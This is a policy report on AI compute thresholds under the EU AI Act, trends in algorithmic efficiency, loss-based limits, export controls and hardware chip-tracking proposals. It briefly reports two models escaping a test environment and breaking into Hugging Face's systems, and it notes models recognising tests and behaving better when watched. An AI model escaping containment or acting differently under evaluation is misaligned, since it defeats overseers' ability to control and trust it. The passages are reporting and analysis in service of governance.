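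Suppose a company in Lyon spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $7 million of H100 time, on adapting Llama 3.1 405B. Meta has published the model's training compute, so the limit is:

(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The company is well below this and owes nothing as a provider. If Meta had kept its figures secret and the company had no way to estimate them, the limit would be:

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

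The same work would then make the company the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. A large developer that does not disclose how much compute it used for training can therefore create legal duties for its customers.

The Commission reasons that a modification of this size will change a model significantly, which is probably true, but much smaller ones can too. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning that cost about 5 percent as much as V3's official training run. If another company had done that work, it would not have become the provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach one-third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

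### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

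The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission's testers request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

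The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The powers took effect days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

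The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because it otherwise relies heavily on what providers tell it.

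Just before enforcement of the AI Act began, the EU amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The regulation mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments, still contains the 10^25 presumption. The official text of Article 52 shows no changes to the rules on notification, rebuttal or designation.

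### How many models have passed the threshold?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The count appears to date from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch looked for likely candidates among the models with the best benchmark scores. Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so for those it relied on users' preferences and how much compute the developer had.

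The number of models with EU duties could be lower than Epoch AI's count, because developers might offer some models only outside the EU and the Commission treats successive versions built on one training run as a single model. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI can't count undisclosed models.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Claims that the AI Office has designated particular models remain unconfirmed. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't need a designation, because the Act automatically classifies it as having systemic risk unless the provider wins an exemption.

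The threshold has fallen a long way behind the frontier. Grok 4's training run used about fifty times as much compute.

### Should the Commission raise the number?

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers concerned about AI risk, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which may explain why the Omnibus did not change the threshold.

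In February 2026, MLex saw an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) adds that the note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. No delegated act appears to have followed by early December.

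The best argument for a higher threshold is that the current one covers models that probably don't meet the Act's own definition. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP today has used about 3 percent of Grok 4's compute. It is unlikely to rival the most advanced models, yet the Act presumes that it does. Officials also receive a notification for each such model, and perhaps a request for exemption, which they have to answer with reasons. With 36 people to evaluate models, time spent on the fortieth-best model leaves less for the most advanced ones.

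But the AI Office can choose which models to test, so a low threshold doesn't force it to divide its attention evenly. The burden on companies is harder to dismiss, because Article 55 applies to every provider above the threshold, whether or not the AI Office tests its model.

The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a dangerous capability doesn't become safer when another company builds a better model. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous in 2026, even if it would have been among the most advanced only in 2025. Developers also need less compute for a given capability each year, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP now is probably more capable than those the negotiators had in mind. The European Commission has suggested that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, which would justify raising the threshold over time. Such adaptation is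 plausible for fake images or phishing emails, where defences can improve, but much less so for pathogens.

A higher threshold would also make designation more important, since the Commission would have to find dangerous models below it itself. That takes more work per model than reading a notification, and the Commission has postponed the criteria that would guide this work. Until it has a reliable way to find such models, it would do better to keep the current threshold and readily exempt providers whose models are far behind the frontier. Those providers would still have to submit an estimate of their compute and evidence of what the model can do, and the Commission could still designate a model it had exempted.

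## Have efficiency gains made compute thresholds obsolete?

A compute threshold is useful only while training compute roughly predicts what a model can do. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds date from late 2023. Since then, developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

### How capability and training compute come apart

A developer with a better network design or cleaner training text can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, the company's leading model in 2020, but scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge.

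Developers can also spend more compute when a model runs. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can request several attempts and keep the best. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 800 billion FLOP per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP. A million such answers would use only 0.2 percent of the compute Meta used to train Llama, and none of it counts towards a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on science and maths benchmarks.

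In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Developers usually leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total, as the EU's guidelines allow.

Finally, a developer can improve a model after its main training run. The EU and California count later training towards the total, but a company can also give the model a search engine, a place to run code, or software that keeps it working on a task for hours, and these tools may need no training. According to Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single improvement made after the main run usually helped as much as training with 5 to 30 times the compute.

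### How quickly the compute requirement falls

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was the first well-known measurement of these gains. It calculated how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at labelling photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months, faster than Moore's law was making hardware cheaper.

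The size of the gain depends somewhat on the baseline. AlexNet was close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Measured against that shorter run, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Language models are harder to compare in this way, because retraining them is expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form:

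prediction error = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as models get larger, and the second shrinks as they train on more text. Both also shrink with time to represent better methods, so a newer model makes smaller errors than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

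Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so savings on the two multiply. If the parameters and tokens a developer needed each halved every 16 months, the compute requirement would halve every eight months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was close to this, at 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

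Several later estimates of efficiency gains are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model. Its median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and its weighted average is 60-fold. "Catch-up" means reproducing a capability that some developer already has, so this rate is the relevant one for a regulator worried about a dangerous capability spreading.

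A trend based on a few models can easily be misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for a year, it would rise 240-million-fold. Statistical models of efficiency growth have a different weakness, since they tend to treat all companies as having equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates if this assumption is dropped.

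*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which Epoch AI converts to about 2.2-fold a year. But none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold estimate assumes that the trend continues over at least a further 100,000-fold increase in compute.

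Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful selection of data.

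The source of efficiency gains matters for thresholds. If the gains appear mainly in very large training runs, a group with a small cluster will benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But if they come mainly from data, the same group can get them by downloading a better public dataset.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 53 months |
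| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Design changes, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 34 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 44 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 15 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |
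| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (80 percent range 2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |

### From 10^26 to 10^25

If the compute requirement halves every eight months, a tenfold fall takes:

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would therefore have needed only 10^25 by January 2026, when California's law took effect with the same threshold as the order. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain per year, it would have needed only 10^25 by October 2024.

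The EU agreed on its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, or roughly $600,000 of H100 time at $2 an hour. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the same capability would take 10^22 FLOP, or about $14,000 of H100 time. That amount of compute is below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

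The second figure is hard to believe. With 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, but a model that small is unlikely to match the best models of 2023 at everything they could do. The faster estimates may be right for particular benchmarks or for a year or two, but compounding them over longer periods is risky.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes from these trends that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold meant to catch dangerous models, and that eventually someone could train such a model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The extreme case is a single gaming card, such as an RTX 4090, which would perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of its peak. That is 24,000 times less than 10^26. The compute needed to train a dangerous model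 would fall that far in nearly ten years if it halved every eight months, or in less than four and a half if it fell tenfold a year. One card has too little memory for a large model, but a few dozen would have much more.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which tracks how the company's models had improved at prediction since GPT-3.5. It reports their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, on OpenAI code held out of training.

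*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over many words. A loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50 percent.

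METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it.

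A faster fall in loss implies faster growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer used multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The chart doesn't show how much of that growth came from compute and how much from efficiency, because OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka wanted the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. With those figures, researchers could compare an old and a new model at the same loss and calculate the efficiency gain directly.

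The jump may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare compute for larger runs. This is consistent with the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the rate since February is weak evidence about the next few years.

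Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code might overstate their improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of open models, partly eases this concern. It measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and reached much the same conclusions with each.

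Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had sped up because of reasoning models, although OpenAI's loss had been almost flat for most of that period. The reverse seems to have happened since then. Loss has broken its trend while two indices of capability have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

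### Are thresholds still worth having?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Small models often outperform much larger ones, as Meta's Llama 3 8B did with Falcon 180B, an older model from Abu Dhabi that took about five times as much compute to train.

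In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and an outsider can in principle check it. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to select which models get a closer look, and tests to determine what precautions each one needs.

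Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well when it catches too many models, because regulators can look at a harmless one and let it go after some paperwork. But when the threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody takes a closer look, and efficiency gains make such misses more likely every year. The EU also relies on its threshold more than Heim and Koessler propose, since a model above it is subject to the full set of systemic-risk duties, not just an inspection.

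Ord's objection, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), concerns inference compute, the compute used to run a model. If developers use it to answer users, a model below the threshold can perform like a much larger one, and the threshold no longer indicates capability. If they use it internally to generate reasoning from which the next model learns, the effect is less clear. The EU's guidelines cover much of this second case, because they count compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data towards the training total.

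They don't deal with the first case. Cost wouldn't necessarily limit the danger, because even though a small company can't afford long reasoning for millions of users, someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only one good answer and could afford to spend heavily on it.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency also helps the largest developers, so they stay ahead. They call this the performance effect, and they call the spread of existing capabilities to more developers the access effect. The performance effect is the strongest reason to keep watching the largest developers.

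Suppose a start-up can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model and a large company can use 10^26. If methods become three times as efficient, the start-up can do what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the large company what used to take 3 × 10^26. Still using 10^24 FLOP, the start-up would match the large company's present model in about four and a half years if the compute needed halves every eight months, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. Governments would have that long to study a new danger and prepare defences, provided that the large company tells them about it.

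A high compute threshold is still a sensible way to find the developers most likely to produce something new, but it has become a bad way to decide that models below it are safe. Heim and Koessler never recommended using it to make that decision, though a law with no other trigger treats those models as safe in practice.

### What could replace them?

Capability tests, which the US government now uses to assess models' hacking ability, measure danger more directly than compute does, but they can only be run once a model exists. Testers can also miss some of what a model can do, especially if someone later gives it better tools. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this trend to continue. They may then behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

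Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust as models improve. The EU debate shows that this is difficult because legislators must first choose what the threshold should track. It has to rise to keep up with the largest training runs, but fall to keep covering a particular danger. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and kept pace with them would now be about 1.2 × 10^27. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, a threshold that tracked that capability would now be about 4 × 10^23, nearly 3,000 times lower.

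Pachocki proposes limiting models by their loss, along with other measurements, instead of their compute. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient training method lowers loss even if the total FLOP stays the same.

But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit on loss per token. Regulators could correct for this, but deliberate evasion would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, however capable it was.

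A limit on loss would also leave developers free to improve models after pretraining. Ivanov compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 percent of the rate for the best open models. If the same is true of closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper also lists drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. As Lorica summarises the argument, such a limit would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

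Another option is to regulate developers by their size or spending, as California and New York partly do with their revenue tests. Total research spending includes experiments and work on existing models, so a company couldn't escape a spending rule by making its final training run smaller. Revenue is a worse test because a well-funded start-up may have a powerful model but no revenue. Either test would miss a small developer that distils a dangerous model cheaply, and neither measures anything about a particular model.

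Combining these measures would probably work best. Officials can use spending to identify the companies that should report regularly, and planned training compute to learn of an unusually large model before it exists. Test results can then determine the precautions, including for models below the threshold.

### Why export controls age differently

A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, but this doesn't relieve a shortage of chips. Export controls limit a country's total computing capacity, so extra inference leaves less for training.

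A shortage also affects the search for better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. There is some support for this assumption. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many promising ideas stop working at larger scales. Companies therefore need large experiments to tell which ideas are worth keeping.

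If American and Chinese developers have the same methods, greater efficiency does not change the ratio between their compute, so export controls can still preserve a lead. However, the controls only delay any particular capability. For example, the BIS rule on remote access lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese companies about 760 H100s, which would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then 27 months from now the same chips could achieve in that time what takes 10^26 FLOP today.

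## Why do governments not track or limit AI chips through the hardware?

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but nothing in the chip enforces this. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip or its firmware (its built-in control software) that report or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Nvidia already offers a tool that checks a chip's location. As of 4 December 2026, no American or European law required any such feature. Congress was close to passing a bill that would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips are tracked, but the department could rely on audits instead of hardware features.

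### The proposed mechanisms

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for security features in AI chips so that outsiders could check developers' claims. The export controls of October 2022 gave researchers another use for such features. A year later, BIS asked the public to suggest technical features that might let it exempt some restricted chips, and two detailed reports followed in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, argued that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features. In the other, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND worked out how a manufacturer could make a chip depend on a renewable licence or keep it from joining a large cluster.

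| Mechanism | What it does | Can existing chips support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Proves which chip is answering and what firmware it runs | Yes, recent data-centre chips |
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Yes, if the chip supports attestation and trusted servers are nearby |
| Expiring licences | Stop or slow a chip that has no current licence | Possibly, through new firmware; a version that resists physical attack needs new chips |
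| Limits on linking | Let a chip exchange data quickly with only a few others | Probably not without new chips or networking hardware |
| Chip registry | Records who holds each chip and where | Yes, any chip with a serial number |
| Flexible guarantees | Enforce rules that the parties can update later | No, they need an added processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure |

**Remote attestation** underlies most of the others. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. A check then works like this:

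1. A distant computer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The distant computer checks the signature against the public key, and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware.

Because the random number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer. But the system works only if the key stays secret. In 2025, academic researchers extracted keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a cloud company's customer lacks but a smuggler has.

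### Finding a chip by timing its answer

A server that can recognise a chip's signature can also time how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, there and back:

distance ≤ (200 km/ms × 10 ms) / 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than that maximum distance, because cables don't run straight and signing the reply takes time. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.

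That is precise enough for a data centre in Singapore. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is more than 1,900 km away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is harder because it is within about 150 km of the Chinese border. The server would have to be nearby, and the answer would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds.

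Locating a chip by timing its replies is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't distinguish between two neighbouring data centres. A slow reply also proves little, because a congested network or a broken machine may have caused it. And anyone who extracts a chip's key can have a different computer reply in its place.

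Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the technology as software that customers could choose to install. The tool estimates location from communication delays and other data that servers send, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It now covers more than 100,000 chips, which is enough for a serious test but less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the older H100s and H200s, so the most reliable part of the tool would miss many of the chips that smugglers have already moved.

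### Licences and limits on linking

A location check can only show that a chip may be missing, while an expiring licence would make the missing chip less useful. The regulator would sign a licence for one specific chip, allowing it a set amount of time or computation, and the chip would count down until it needed a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a file, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

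If each licence covered 10^21 FLOP, a chip running at the speed Meta achieved with its H100s would use one up in 29 days, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 licences. A regulator would therefore learn about large runs from the licence requests, and could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had disappeared.

James Petrie, an engineer who has designed several of these mechanisms, argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add such licences to existing chips within a year. The chips would need to reject unapproved firmware, prevent a return to older versions and keep a record that the owner can't reset. Public documents suggested that the H100 could do all three. Petrie conceded that this version would be vulnerable to physical attack, but thought that repeating the attack on thousands of chips might be expensive.

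Kulp and colleagues' other design, the "fixed set", would assign each chip to a small group at the factory. Chips could exchange data at full speed within the group, but only slowly with anything outside it. A buyer could still serve customers or do research, but could not build a large training cluster. A group of 64 H100s working at Meta's pace would need more than twelve years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

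It is hard to decide how slow the connections outside a fixed set of chips must be. BIS's first interconnect limit was too high to stop DeepSeek from training V3 on H800s. A fixed set would need a much lower limit, and even that would become less effective as developers learn to train over slower connections.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a series of papers by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes hardware that could enforce different rules as needed. A separate processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's instructions and data against whatever rules the parties had agreed. A sealed enclosure would reveal or resist tampering. Several governments could share control over updates, so that none could change the rules alone. This is the most ambitious proposal and the furthest from use, since nobody has shown that such an enclosure can withstand a well-funded state with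 years to study it.

### A registry with spot checks

A chip registry needs the least technology. The seller would record each chip's serial number and buyer, later owners would report transfers, and inspectors would ask to see a random sample. Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry with random inspections in 2023, in another CNAS paper.

A small sample goes a long way. Say a company has 10,000 chips on record and has secretly sold 500 of them. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 60 chips are present is:

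0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

They would catch the company about 95 percent of the time. If it had sold only 50 chips, they would need to check about 600 for the same chance.

Inspectors have to choose chips at random and give the company little time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill before Congress calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move chips around. Someone can also copy a serial number onto another chip, so on newer hardware an inspector would do better to request a cryptographically signed response from the chip.

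### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote came in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

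By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) predicted that the Senate would attach the act to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, along with two other bills, one on chip sales and one on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last that supporters needed. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it.

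The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June is probably a fair guide to it. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that go abroad. The department could choose among:

- on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all its chips are accounted for
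- location checks that time a chip's answers
- any other method that gives good evidence the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination

The act could become law without making any hardware-enabled mechanism compulsory. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, features that stop a chip outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip, though that wording doesn't forbid them either. The department could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department had already tried its other powers.

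The deadlines have slipped as the bill has advanced. Rehman points out that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms. The 2026 text gives it a year, then up to two years after enactment to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. If the bill passes this month on those terms, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce also no longer has to require them, even if it finds them appropriate. Between March and June, the bill changed from requiring reports of chips that fail their checks to saying that the final rule "may include" such a requirement.

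Public money is not much of an obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It is unclear whether ten people could oversee millions of chips.

### Would it work, and would it be safe?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less worried. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked with them on the details, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia runs location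 software on 100,000 chips, so the idea is hardly untested. Feasibility remains a good objection to fixed sets and flexible guarantees.

Security is a more serious concern. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer replied that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access that researchers found to be flawed. He also distinguished hardware controls from software that an owner chooses to install, such as a phone's location finder.

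The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that the act's compulsory location features could weaken the systems that run on the chips. Supporters answer that recent chips can already sign a random number, and that doing so doesn't require a chip to accept any outside command. The June text also directs the department to prioritize reducing security and confidentiality risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

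That answer is good for location checks but poor for licences, because a licensing system is a slow remote off switch. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anybody, and an attacker who blocked renewals could disable thousands of data centres within weeks. A government could also withhold renewals in a trade dispute. Foreign buyers have some reason to worry about this after June 2026, when the Commerce Department suddenly banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

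Privacy is easier to protect, though this depends on the method. A timed answer reveals a chip's identity and rough position. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence collects more data because it also monitors the health of a company's machines. Nvidia publishes the software as open source, so customers can inspect it. Huizenga's text requires the department to explain how its rules would apply in countries that restrict the export of data.

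### Would buyers go elsewhere?

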